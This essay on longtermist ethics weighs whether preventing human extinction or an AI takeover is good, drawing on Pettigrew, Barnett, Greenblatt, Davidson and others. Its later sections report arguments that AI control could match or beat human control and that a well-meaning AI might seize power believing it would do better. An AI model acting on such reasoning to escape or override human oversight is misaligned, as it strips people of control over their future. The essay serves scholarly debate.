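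A bigger difficulty is that people often cause suffering without wanting it. Factory farming exists because people like cheap meat, and hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer. Something similar could happen with digital minds, or conscious computer programs. Future people might create enormous numbers of them as workers, experimental subjects or entertainment, and they might be unable to protect themselves. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis 2022) treats this as one of the main uncertainties about the future. Beings with power can look after their own interests, but the welfare of those without it depends on whether the powerful care about them. So far, people have shown very little concern for small and unfamiliar minds.

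Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that a little concern could do a lot of good. Given the same resources, the welfare of a mind designed to be as happy as possible would far exceed the suffering of a mind designed to work. Even if most future people were indifferent, a few altruists who created happy minds could outweigh all the accidental harm. But someone could also design minds to suffer as much as possible, and Anthis lists several motives, including revenge, punishment, sadism and threats. One ruler might threaten to torture a million simulated copies of a rival unless the rival hands over territory. This is a problem for the argument that few possible preferences are the opposite of ours, because someone making a threat looks for whatever the victim most wants to avoid. However, threats may rarely have to be carried out, and societies could commit to ignoring them.

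Anthis quotes David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's definition of suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that would cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Even if such events are unlikely, they could make the expected value of humanity's survival negative.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that space settlement by humanity's descendants has positive expected value on most views that care about welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. Anthis scored the arguments on each side and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe different ways of adding up rough personal judgments, so they are not the probabilities of good and bad futures. The two analyses consider much of the same evidence but reach different conclusions.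 The preferences argument gives a reason to expect more deliberate good than deliberate harm, but nobody has an equally good reason to think that the side effects on powerless minds will be small.

### How good a surviving future would be

Supporters of work on extinction often assume that if humanity survives, things will go about as well as they could. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes this. It divides the value of an act x, compared with a baseline b in which the donor wastes her money, into two parts:

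ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

Here P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The first part is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from improving the future humanity would have if it survives.

Improving humanity's chance of survival can conflict with improving the quality of its future. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% worse. If the future is worth 100 units without that government, creating it adds 1 unit of expected value by preventing extinction and subtracts 5 by making the future worse. Someone who cared only about preventing existential catastrophe would still support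 it.

Forethought considers several reasons for thinking that surviving futures will nearly all be excellent. One is that any decent society will eventually work out what is best and do it. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind. Another reason is that future people could be so rich that they spend nearly all their extra money on moral goals, even if they care about those goals only slightly. This could happen if a person's utility is f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on herself and y is spending on moral goals, and f levels off while g keeps rising linearly. Forethought answers that some selfish desires have no limit either, such as the desire to collect galaxies. Moral goals can also be mistaken, and rich believers might fill the universe with temples to their god.

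These objections suggest that the average surviving future is much worse than the best one, but they don't show that it is worse than nothing. A universe full of temples is a wasted opportunity, but it is bad only if somebody suffers in it. But the less good a typical future contains, the less suffering it takes to outweigh that good. If we apply Forethought's formula to extinction alone, K_b has to cover every future in which people survive, including the terrible ones, so preventing extinction is good only if the average value of all these futures is positive.

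### How much suffering counts

Two people could agree on the probability of every future and still disagree about whether survival is good. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) presents a model that shows where the answer changes. The model has four possible futures, and its unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
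|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people live blissfully for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre future, or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Ten billion people live in misery for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Pettigrew assumes the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one because longtermists usually expect past improvements in welfare to continue. He then imagines a donation that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion. The happy future contributes 10¹⁴ units to the expected value of survival, the mediocre one about 10¹¹, and the miserable one −10¹². The donation is therefore worth roughly 10⁻⁵ × 10¹⁴ units, or a billion years of happy life.

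This calculation uses a total view, which adds up everyone's welfare and counts a year of misery as exactly as bad as a year of bliss is good. Many people think extreme suffering matters more than that. If each year of misery counts w times as much, the surviving futures are worth about 10¹⁴ + 10¹¹ − w × 10¹² units, and the value of the donation changes as follows.

| Weight on misery (w) | Value of the donation |
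|---|---|
| 1 | +1 billion |
| 50 | +510 million |
| 100 | +1 million |
| 101 | −9 million |
| 200 | −1 billion |

Just above 100, the same donation goes from helpful to harmful, although nothing about the world has changed.

The margin of a hundred ignores any suffering in the mediocre future, which is by far the most likely one. Suppose that future always lasts a billion years, and that one year of life in every 10,000 is as bad as life in the miserable future, with enough happiness elsewhere to keep the total at 10¹¹. It then contains 10¹⁵ years of misery, which the total view treats as fully offset. Someone who gives misery a weight of only 1.1 would find survival about neutral, and any higher weight would make it bad.

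The value of happiness may also have an upper limit. Forethought describes a modest utopia of a hundred billion happy and free people, and notes that it goes against common sense to accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of anything better. One explanation is that value has an upper limit and the modest utopia is already close to it. If happiness has a limit and misery doesn't, survival can have negative expected value. With Pettigrew's probabilities and equal weights, it does if the limit is below about 9 × 10¹⁶ units, slightly under 1% of the value assigned earlier to the long happy future.

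Some views go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that two quite ordinary-looking claims lead there:

1. However many good lives we add to a population, the result is worse overall if they come with enough lives that are slightly below worth living.
2. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives slightly below worth living.

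Mogensen also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better. Given these assumptions, the second claim must hold even for a single tortured life. If one such life were no worse than k slightly bad ones, then m of them would be no worse than m × k slightly bad ones, and the claim denies this for some m. Now let X be the existing population, Y any number of wonderful lives, L a slightly bad life and T a tortured one. Writing ≻ for "is better than", there is a number n for which

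X ≻ X + Y + nL ≻ X + Y + T.

The first step is claim 1. The second step holds because one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Adding nobody would therefore be better than adding one tortured life along with any number of wonderful ones. This amounts to giving the worst lives infinite weight in the table above.

Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. Someone could avoid it by accepting that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony, or that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones. Both claims are hard to believe. If we drop the assumption that all populations are comparable, the argument still implies that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness, and a future with trillions of people could easily reach that number.

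Mogensen gives two reasons for caution about this conclusion, which seems to favour extinction. First, the threshold for a tortured life might be so extreme that nobody will ever live one. Second, a ranking of populations doesn't by itself determine what we should do. There could be reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on the welfare of future people. *Why prevent human extinction?* by Fanciullo discusses recent proposals of this kind, such as the idea that humanity's existence is valuable for its own sake. Such a value would count in favour of survival, but it is difficult to say how much torture it could outweigh.

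### If creating happy people isn't a benefit

On person-affecting views, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, so creating happy people who would otherwise never exist does no good. Extinction would still be a disaster because, as *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out, it would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 of AI safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion. It would therefore save about 0.008 lives, compared with 0.025 for $100 spent on bed nets. AI safety work would beat bed nets if the risk were ten times their deliberately low estimate of 0.1%, but its benefits would then be similar to those of a good health charity rather than astronomical.

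That assumes future people don't count either way. Many who see no benefit in creating happy people still think it is bad to create miserable ones. On Pettigrew's numbers, survival brings an expected 10¹² years of misery. If extinction took 40 years of life from each of 8 billion people, they would lose about 3 × 10¹¹ years in total, so a person with this asymmetric view would find survival worse. Even a one-in-ten-million chance of the miserable future is enough for this, because the happy future no longer offsets it.

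### Aversion to risk

Pettigrew himself keeps the same values but changes the decision rule. He uses Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets people give worse outcomes more weight than expected value theory does. An outcome's weight is R(the chance of doing at least that well) minus R(the chance of doing better), for some function R. If R(x) = x^1.5, a birdwatcher would prefer a guaranteed 36 new species to a 50% chance of 100, which is cautious but not unusual.

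The same attitude reverses the conclusion about extinction. The weight of the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while that of the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 6.7 million, almost five times the weight of the happy one. By this standard, reducing the risk of extinction makes things worse, and a charity working for a peaceful end to humanity would be the better choice. Pettigrew expects many readers to take this as proof that something is wrong with longtermists' values or with consequentialism, and he doesn't say which conclusion they should draw.

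He also thinks that even people who are comfortable with risk should act cautiously here, because their choice affects others. If a climber is leading a roped party up a dangerous slope and knows that several of the others would rather go down, she should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains this better. They add that our choices affect future people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a woman can have either a cautious child now, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, or an adventurous child later, who is sure to be satisfied. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude favours the other option.

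Their most practical objection is that hastening extinction is a bad way to prevent a miserable future. Not everyone would agree to stop having children, so extinction would probably require something like a major war, which could itself lead to lasting misery. However risk-averse someone is, it would be better to reduce the chance of a miserable future by raising the chance of a happy or mediocre one than to reduce it by the same amount by raising the chance of extinction. This is a convincing case against promoting extinction, but it doesn't show that a cautious donor should pay to prevent it. On Pettigrew's numbers, she would still do better to leave the risk of extinction alone and spend her money on making a miserable future less likely.

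### The option of stopping later

If it is so hard to tell whether the future will be good, perhaps we should leave the decision to people who know more. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can tell today whether a long future would be good.
2. If humanity survives, later generations will understand the question better.
3. If they conclude that the future would be bad, they will be able and willing to prevent it, for example by not settling space.
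4. Extinction cannot be undone, so it would take this choice away.

The expected value of survival is therefore higher than it would be if nobody could change course later. The difference is the option value of survival, and some people give a similar reason for slowing down AI.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that option value is nearly always positive but think it is fairly small. In their model, the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option adds 0.07. For comparison, if the possible values followed a bell curve centred on zero, and later generations always recognised a bad future and replaced it with nothing, the option would be worth about 0.22.

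The third premise is the weak point. To turn down space settlement for moral reasons, later generations would need to understand what it would lead to, care enough to give up its economic rewards, and stop every group that wanted to go anyway. People like that would probably settle space well. The worst futures are more likely to be run by cruel or indifferent people or machines, who wouldn't choose to give up settlement.

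In an invented example, there is a 50% chance of a good future worth 10, a 40% chance of a slightly bad one worth −1, and a 10% chance of a terrible one worth −100. The expected value is 5 − 0.4 − 10 = −5.4. If people always prevented the slightly bad future but never the terrible one, it would rise only to −5, because the terrible future accounts for almost all of the expected loss.

Anthis considers the argument circular. Pessimists doubt that survival is good because they expect humanity to use its options badly, so telling them that humanity will have options doesn't answer them. Humanity would also have no simple way to shut itself down, especially once self-replicating probes have left for other stars, and even decent people might be unable to bring themselves to do it. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that impartial reasons will probably favour ending the species at some point, while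 the last generations' own attachments and projects will be reasons to go on.

Anthis allows that option value could be substantial for someone who expects to have real influence over what humanity does after a near-term danger has passed. It could also matter to someone who trusts people but fears that evolution or aliens will ruin the future. For most donors, though, the option-value argument adds a little to an estimate that is already close to zero and doesn't address the futures that pessimists fear most.

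### Uncertain value and value that cannot be weighed

A donor can be very unsure how the future will go and still assign it a definite expected value, so this uncertainty need not make her clueless about survival in the complex sense. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) considers an extreme case in which we know nothing about how good life will be in a million years. This may be our situation, since experts' political forecasts in Philip Tetlock's research became little better than chance about five years ahead. The paper argues that we should then consider good and bad futures equally likely, which makes the expected value of the long-term future zero. In that case, preventing extinction is worth little more than the deaths it averts, and some global health charities do more good for the money.

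If the distant effects cancelled out, this would be simple cluelessness, but it isn't clear that they do. The case for optimism relies on what people tend to want, and the case for pessimism relies on how they treat animals and might treat digital minds. Nothing guarantees that such different kinds of evidence balance. Tetlock's experts had to forecast particular events. The claim that people will go on preferring happiness to misery is much less specific than those forecasts, so it could stay true for far longer.

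Pettigrew's model can show the difference in numbers. If we keep the combined probability of the two extreme futures at about 1 in 100,000, ignore the mediocre one, and let q be the probability that an extreme future is happy, then humanity's survival has an expected value of (2q − 1) × 10¹⁴ units, and the donation is worth about (2q − 1) billion. If the donor is sure that q is 0.5, this comes to zero, and the benefit to people alive today, worth as much as 3 million years, is enough to favour giving. If she instead thinks the arguments justify any q from 0.4 to 0.99, the donation is worth between −200 million and +980 million, and adding 3 million years still leaves zero within the range.

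The preferences argument might allow her to exclude every value of q below one half. If she also thinks a year of misery is no worse than a year of bliss is good, survival is better than extinction on every remaining probability function. But if she takes seriously the view that misery matters 200 times as much as bliss, q would have to be above 0.995. To get a single answer, she would need to decide how likely each moral view is and how to compare their scales of value, and she may be as unsure about that as she is about the future.

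These doubts concern the choice between a world with people and a world without them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's point about miserable futures still applies, since turning a miserable future into a happy one of the same size is an improvement whatever positive weight we give to suffering and whatever our attitude to risk. The value of preventing an AI takeover would likewise be less vulnerable to these doubts if the takeover led to a worse world full of minds that can suffer, which depends on what the AI would do with the world.

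## Whether a future run by AI would be worse than one run by humans

After an AI takeover, AI systems could build a civilization of their own, so the world would not necessarily be empty. How good that future would be depends partly on what the civilization was like and whether anyone in it was conscious.

### Three outcomes called AI catastrophe

People use the phrase "AI catastrophe" for at least three outcomes. In the first, AI causes human extinction and then stops working too. For example, an AI-designed pathogen might kill everyone, leaving nobody to run the power stations that AI needs. Animals would still live on Earth.

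In the second outcome, the AI survives and spreads through space, but nothing in its civilization is conscious. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn everything within reach into paperclips. If only welfare matters, such a civilization has no value. This outcome would also be harder to undo than the first, since another intelligent species could evolve on an empty Earth but not on one covered in factories.

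In the third, there is a huge population of conscious AIs. Greaves and MacAskill take this possibility seriously because an AI with almost any large goal, such as building the grandest possible temples, would benefit from settling other star systems and from a large workforce. Nearly all the workers might be AIs, but their welfare would still count.

Let H be the value of a future run by humans and A the value of a populous AI civilization. If we ignore wild animals and assign zero value to a world without conscious minds, preventing each outcome is worth the following.

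| What the takeover leads to | Value of preventing it | Good if |
|---|---|---|
| An empty Earth | H | H is positive |
| Expansion without conscious minds | H | H is positive |
| A populous AI civilization | H − A | H is greater than A |

Of the three outcomes, it is reasonable to treat the first two as having roughly zero value, but the third needs an argument. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) lists human extinction and takeover by misaligned AI together as "roughly zero-value" futures. The estimate that $100 of AI safety work is as good as saving 100 lives also depends on how bad the third outcome is, because Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe refers to a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction. If the typical takeover left a civilization worth 70% of a human one, preventing it would be worth only 30% as much, and the $100 would be as good as saving 30 lives.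 If the AI civilization were better than the human one, preventing the takeover would do harm.

### The argument that a civilization exists either way

Greaves and MacAskill see the third outcome as a strength of their case. Someone who thinks humanity's future will be bad on balance has no reason to prevent extinction. But if a long-lasting civilization will exist whoever is in charge, she can still want that civilization to go better. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the human future −10 and the AI future −50. Preventing extinction would then make things worse by 10, while preventing a takeover would make them better by 40.

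This argument works only if the takeover is likely enough to produce a populous civilization. If the probability of that is q, and the takeover otherwise leaves a world worth zero, preventing it is worth H − qA. With the numbers above, that is −10 + 50q, which is positive only if q is more than 20%. A pessimist who doubts that AIs will be conscious therefore still has reason to think that preventing takeover is bad.

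The bigger problem is the assumption that H is greater than A. Greaves and MacAskill are right that work on AI safety and policy aims to improve the civilization's path, but it does so only if human control leads to a better civilization than AI control. Pessimists about humanity have particular reason to question that, because their main evidence is how people treat farmed animals and might treat digital minds, which counts against human control specifically. If we swap the two numbers, so that the human future is worth −50 and the AI future −10, preventing the takeover makes things worse by 40.

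The comparison is between a future in which humans, or AIs that do what humans want, decide how to use the universe's resources and one in which AIs with goals nobody chose make those decisions. The human future could still consist almost entirely of digital minds, because Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. Getting AI to do what people want also doesn't guarantee a good result, because people may want the wrong things, as *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* points out.

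### The case for AI successors

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that total utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer human control to control by unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that don't share human preferences. Total utilitarians want as much welfare as possible and don't care whose it is. If AIs will satisfy their own preferences either way, changing those preferences to match ours does no obvious good. Aligning AIs would do good if it led to more conscious beings, and Barnett considers two reasons why it might.

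Barnett doubts that aligned AIs would be more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones, since developers will probably train both on much the same data. He also thinks consciousness may not be rare. Octopuses and humans are both probably conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Many theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and an AI could process information in the same way. Even an AI with a silly goal might enjoy achieving it. Barnett sees no great moral difference between a person's desire for a luxury watch and an AI's desire for a paperclip.

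The other reason is that some people want to fill the universe with happy beings, and AIs that share human preferences might help them. Barnett replies that few people want this. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious creatures to use them, as with animals raised for meat. He expects people in an aligned future to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. Whether their AI workers are conscious would then depend on whether conscious or unconscious AIs are cheaper to run, as in an unaligned future. There could also be far more AIs than humans, so a future that makes a small human population extremely rich might contain less total welfare than an unaligned one.

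He concludes that alignment could be good or bad for a total utilitarian and that its value is "plausibly approximately neutral". The first claim may be right, but the second doesn't follow from it. A donor can be clueless about which future is better without thinking that the two are equally good, since one might be far better than the other.

Barnett is also sympathetic to AIs for their own sake. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that he would be happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future, as he would human children who didn't share his exact values. Paul Christiano, whom he quotes in the longer post, thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to companies. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe, maximizing its own strange version of profit. Such an AI might well be conscious, in which case we should treat it decently, but that alone wouldn't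 give us a reason to let it decide what happens to other stars.

### Whether anyone would try to make the future good

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Barnett's post, thinks it concentrates on the wrong source of value. He expects most of the future's value to come from beings who deliberately try to create good lives, and very little to come from workers who happen to be conscious while they make something else. He thinks economic production would use only a small fraction of the available computing power, and that a mind designed to have a wonderful life could contain far more value than one designed to work.

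If he is right, it matters less that most people are selfish. Suppose 10% of people, weighted by wealth, want to create good lives on a vast scale and the other 90% compete for status. The status-seekers may spend their money on land on Earth or on the most beautiful stars, leaving the altruists to buy most of the computing power cheaply. AIs might be selfish as well, but Greenblatt thinks selfishness lowers the value of both futures about equally. If so, the comparison depends mainly on what the altruists in each future would do.

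Even here, small differences in values could have large effects. Greenblatt guesses that if two groups both tried to create the best possible experiences, one group's results could easily be worth a hundredth as much by the other's standards. To use invented numbers, computing power might produce 1 unit of value when used for ordinary work and 100 when deliberately put to its best use, by the standards of whoever is judging.

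| Who runs the future | Share of computing power aimed at good lives | Value per unit of that share | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10% | 100 | 10.9 |
| AIs with a different idea of a good life | 10% | 1 | 1.0 |
| AIs with a similar idea of a good life | 25% | 50 | 13.3 |

The human future is about eleven times as good as the first AI future but worse than the second. So Greenblatt's point about deliberate effort favours humans only if they are more likely than AIs to make the effort, or have a better idea of what to aim for.

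Barnett questions why anyone should expect a future run by AI to be worse than one run by humans. He argues that AIs learn from human writing, so they will probably share our moral concepts, and some might be more utilitarian than we are. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans who reflect for a long time to end up largely agreeing with one another, and with him. He expects less agreement from AIs, because current training methods may give them complicated and slightly distorted values. They may also care about particular results in the world and not about their own experiences, in which case they wouldn't try to make themselves happy. He says this isn't his full case for human control. Nobody has observed humans or AIs reflecting for thousands of years, and DiGiovanni raises the possibility that humans are unusually stubborn about philosophy.

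Keeping humans in charge for now might be safer, because they could hand over to AI successors later if that turned out to be better, whereas AIs that had seized control would be unlikely to hand it back. Barnett rejects this argument because he thinks it assumes that human values are special, and because new generations will replace today's humans anyway. Like the earlier option-value argument, it also depends on the people in charge recognising a better successor and being willing to give up power to it.

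### What an AI that took over would be like

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that AIs may well be kinder than people. Evolution favoured ancestors who were selfish when they could get away with it, and people still often gain from behaving badly. Developers try to reward only good behaviour in AIs, and they can watch an AI much more closely than a society can watch its members. Davidson considered the chatbots of the time patient, honest and kind by human standards. He also thinks people are more prone to sadism and revenge, which could lead to the worst futures.

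One problem with projecting this forward, as Davidson says himself, is that later systems may get most of their training from automated tasks, such as writing software, where the reward depends on success. This could produce drives like making constant progress and avoiding anything unnecessary for the task. An AI that ran the universe on such drives might waste most of it, although he still expects some training in good behaviour to have an effect.

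The second problem is selection. The AIs that matter here are those that would take over, and their values may differ from the average AI's. Suppose 90% of powerful AIs have good values and would seize control 1% of the time, while the other 10% have bad values and would do so half the time. Then about 85% of takeovers would be by AIs with bad values.

Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect may be weaker than it looks. Whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on how much it respects laws and other people's control, and less on what it would do with the power. An AI could care about human welfare and take over because it thinks it would do a better job. If AIs with good values took over 20% of the time in the example, only about 22% of takeovers would be by AIs with bad values. A takeover is strong evidence that training failed to make an AI cooperative, but nobody knows how closely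 cooperativeness is tied to an AI's other values, so it is unclear how much a takeover reveals about them.

Davidson mainly compares AI takeover with takeover by one person or a small group, but an ordinary, divided human society could also treat AIs badly. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them become a threat. If so, futures in which humans stay in control may often depend on wronging a vast number of digital minds. A future run by AIs might also contain suffering. A commenter on Barnett's post notes that AIs would probably spend most of their time working, and that fear and stress might help them do it well.

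### When a near miss is worse than a complete miss

MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, raises the worry that, for someone who cares most about preventing suffering, a paperclip maximizer might be one of the better outcomes. An AI with no interest in conscious minds might never create any. An AI that has learned some human values would be more interested in them and might create enormous numbers, some of whom would suffer. It might also get into conflicts with other agents who threatened to cause suffering.

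Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answers with an analogy to darts. The bullseye is a future that people would be glad of. Some other parts of the board are terrible futures, in which an AI's goals resemble ours but are wrong in a crucial way, as when a software error turns "minimize suffering" into "maximize suffering". A dart that misses the board is an AI whose goals have nothing to do with minds, and it scores zero. If we would otherwise miss the board, improving our aim a little could be dangerous. Byrnes thinks we will hit the board regardless, because everyone who builds an AI wants it to do roughly what they intend. Better aim should then bring us closer to the bullseye.

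MichaelStJules isn't persuaded, because there may be no clear edge to the board, and even near the bullseye, an AI with more human values might create more minds and so more opportunities for suffering. Byrnes says his view depends on the kind of AI he expects, and that other designs could plausibly end up with random goals. Their disagreement shows that the value of a takeover need not rise steadily as the AI's goals get closer to ours, and by a suffering-focused standard, it could fall a long way before it rises.

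### Whose values do the judging

Much of the disagreement about AI successors would remain even if everyone agreed on what they would be like.

| What the judge cares about | How human control compares with an AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Total welfare | Better only if it leads to more welfare |
| Mainly preventing suffering | Possibly worse than expansion without conscious minds |
| The survival of the human species | Better if the takeover would end the species |
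| People alive today | Better if the takeover would kill or impoverish them |

The last two rows give Barnett's reasons for supporting alignment work despite his doubts about its long-term value. He rejects the third view because it favours a species over the interests of individuals, but accepts that people alive now have a strong interest in AIs that don't kill them. That interest is a good reason to work on AI safety, but not one with astronomical stakes.

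Others think this impartiality is the mistake. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* argues that utilitarian thinking at AI companies endangers humanity. If no species deserves preference, a utilitarian could favour replacing humanity with happier machines. The article compares favouring our own species to parents' special care for their children, which utilitarians also find hard to defend. Someone who thinks we may favour our own kind in this way can prefer a human future to an equally happy AI one. But she would need to decide how far that preference extends, since our distant descendants may have little in common with us.

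A person's own values affect the comparison even if they want to be impartial. Rohin Shah, another commenter on Barnett's post, offers a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts, including yours. The sets that humans hold and the sets that AIs hold are drawn at random from these, except that humans certainly hold yours. If humans hold 1,000 sets and divide resources equally among them, yours gets a thousandth of the resources. Under AI control, your expected share is a millionth, however many sets the AIs hold.

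On these assumptions, you should prefer human control by a factor of a thousand. But human control comes out ahead only because a human is judging the outcome. An AI could use the same model to show that AI control is a thousand times better. The model also includes no partial credit for values close to yours, and if AIs learn their values from human writing, those values may be much closer to yours than a random draw would be.

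Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) discusses the economist Robin Hanson's complaint that people who worry about AI treat it as an alien "other" and want too much control over the values that shape the future. Carlsmith doesn't accept all of this, but in *Being nicer than Clippy* he considers the related worry that if we can't trust an AI to reshape the universe because its values differ from ours, we may not be able to trust most other humans either, since they too might reach conclusions we would hate. A donor who thinks almost any difference in values ruins the future should expect little from human control unless she holds it herself. If she thinks large differences are tolerable, she has less reason to fear the AI.

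She might try to avoid this by judging both futures by whatever values are correct, instead of her own. This makes human control look less safe, because our values may be mistaken. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad consider arguments that natural selection gave us some of our values for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. If these arguments succeed, we should change our values drastically. An AI that accepted them might stop sharing human values because it had reasoned better than we do, or because a bad argument had misled it. People who still held the old values would find it hard to tell which had happened.

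Greaves and MacAskill's own defence also does not extend to some person-affecting views, on which futures that contain different people are incomparable, so neither a human nor an AI civilization could be better. They find these views implausible, and prefer versions that pair the members of the two populations and compare the welfare of each pair. On those versions a happier civilization is better, whoever lives in it, but we still need to know which one would be happier.

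### A comparison with numbers

DiGiovanni gives a range of values for each kind of future, as part of a model with four possible trajectories. He says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air" and uses them to show what follows when nobody can justify narrower ranges. On his scale, a future run by relatively benevolent humans is worth between 0.2 and 2. An AI-run future is worth between 0 and 1, though it never exceeds 0.7 in his worked cases. With 0.7 as the upper limit, the advantage of human control at the extremes is as follows:

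| | AI future worth 0 | AI future worth 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human future worth 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Human future worth 2 | +2.0 | +1.3 |

Human control is better whenever the human future is worth more than 0.7 or the AI future is worth less than 0.2. The AI future could be better only when both values fall between 0.2 and 0.7. If a donor treated every pair of values as equally likely, the AI future would have about a 10% chance of being better. The human future would have an average value of 1.1, against 0.35 for the AI future, so she would clearly prefer human control.

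She can't reason this way if the ranges represent expected values on the different probability functions in her set. The unanimity rule then doesn't rank the two futures, because on some of those functions the one run by humans is worse, by as much as 0.5. Suppose the reference future, worth 1 on this scale, is worth 100 trillion lives, and $100 of safety work lowers the chance of takeover by one in a trillion. The expected value of that work then ranges from a loss of 50 lives to a gain of 200, even though it lowers the risk of takeover as intended.

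But overlapping ranges don't always prevent a ranking. DiGiovanni assumes, for simplicity, that the values of the different futures vary independently, but they might depend on the same unknowns, such as how much a happy digital mind is worth. If the AI future were worth 35% of the human one on every function, its value would range from 0.07 to 0.7, and the human future's from 0.2 to 2. The ranges would still overlap, yet human control would always be better. Other doubts affect the two futures differently. If humans are likely to exploit digital minds and AIs are not, for example, that lowers the value of only the human future. The donor therefore can't decide whether she can rank the futures from their separate ranges alone, and has to compare them under each set of assumptions.

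Doubts about AI consciousness can also be enough to rank human control above an AI takeover. Suppose a conscious AI civilization could be worth at most 0.7, and she is sure that the chance of a takeover leading to one is at most one in four. The expected value of a takeover is then at most 0.175, which is below even the worst human value of 0.2. This result depends on human futures having positive expected value, a question that Greaves and MacAskill's argument was supposed to avoid. If the human range started at −0.3 instead, an empty Earth would be better than human control on some functions.

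Greenblatt thinks that influencing the preferences of AIs that might seize power could do a great deal of good even if Barnett is right about human control. If this work raises the value of an AI future from 0.1 to 0.4 and changes nothing else, it makes things better whether the human future is worth 0.2 or 2, so the case for it doesn't depend on which future is better. The donor would still have to know which preferences to encourage, and MichaelStJules worries that giving an AI more human values could lead to more suffering.

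## Whether alien civilizations would fill the space humanity left

The comparisons so far assume that if humanity and its machines disappeared, the stars they would have settled would stay empty. But aliens might settle them instead. The loss from extinction would then be only the difference in value between what humanity would have done with those stars and what the aliens do with them. That difference could be small or even negative.

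### The replacement formula

Let V be the value of the future if humanity survives and settles space. Let f be the share of humanity's resources that others would eventually use if humanity died out, and a the value they would get from each unit of resources, relative to ours. Others would produce f × a × V, so extinction costs

V − f·a·V = V(1 − f·a).

If f is 0.8, the cost depends on a as follows.

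| Value per unit relative to ours (a) | Cost of extinction, as a share of V |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 140% |
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 28% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.25 | 0% |
| 1.5 | −20% |

If aliens would use the space nearly as well as we would, 72% of the apparent loss from human extinction disappears. If a, the value they would create relative to what we would create in the same space, exceeds 1.25, preventing our extinction does harm because it stops them from creating more value than we would. If aliens are cruel (a below zero), our survival is more valuable than it first appeared, because we would keep some of the universe from them.

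The formula assumes that V is positive. Someone who expects humanity's future to be bad should compare the two totals directly. If that future is worth −10, and aliens would use the same resources to create a future worth −20, the total after extinction is 0.8 × −20 = −16. Survival, at −10, is better by 6.

Only resources that humanity would otherwise have used count towards f. Aliens who stay on their own planets replace nothing, and aliens who arrive in a billion years can't replace the people who would have lived on Earth over the next million years. The replacement argument therefore barely affects Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of future lives, which covers only that period, but it does apply to their main estimate, which includes space settlement.

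### How common expanding civilizations are

To estimate f, we need to know how many other civilizations will spread through space. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only where they meet each other. The model has three parameters: how the chance of a civilization appearing rises over time, how often grabby civilizations arise, and how fast they spread.

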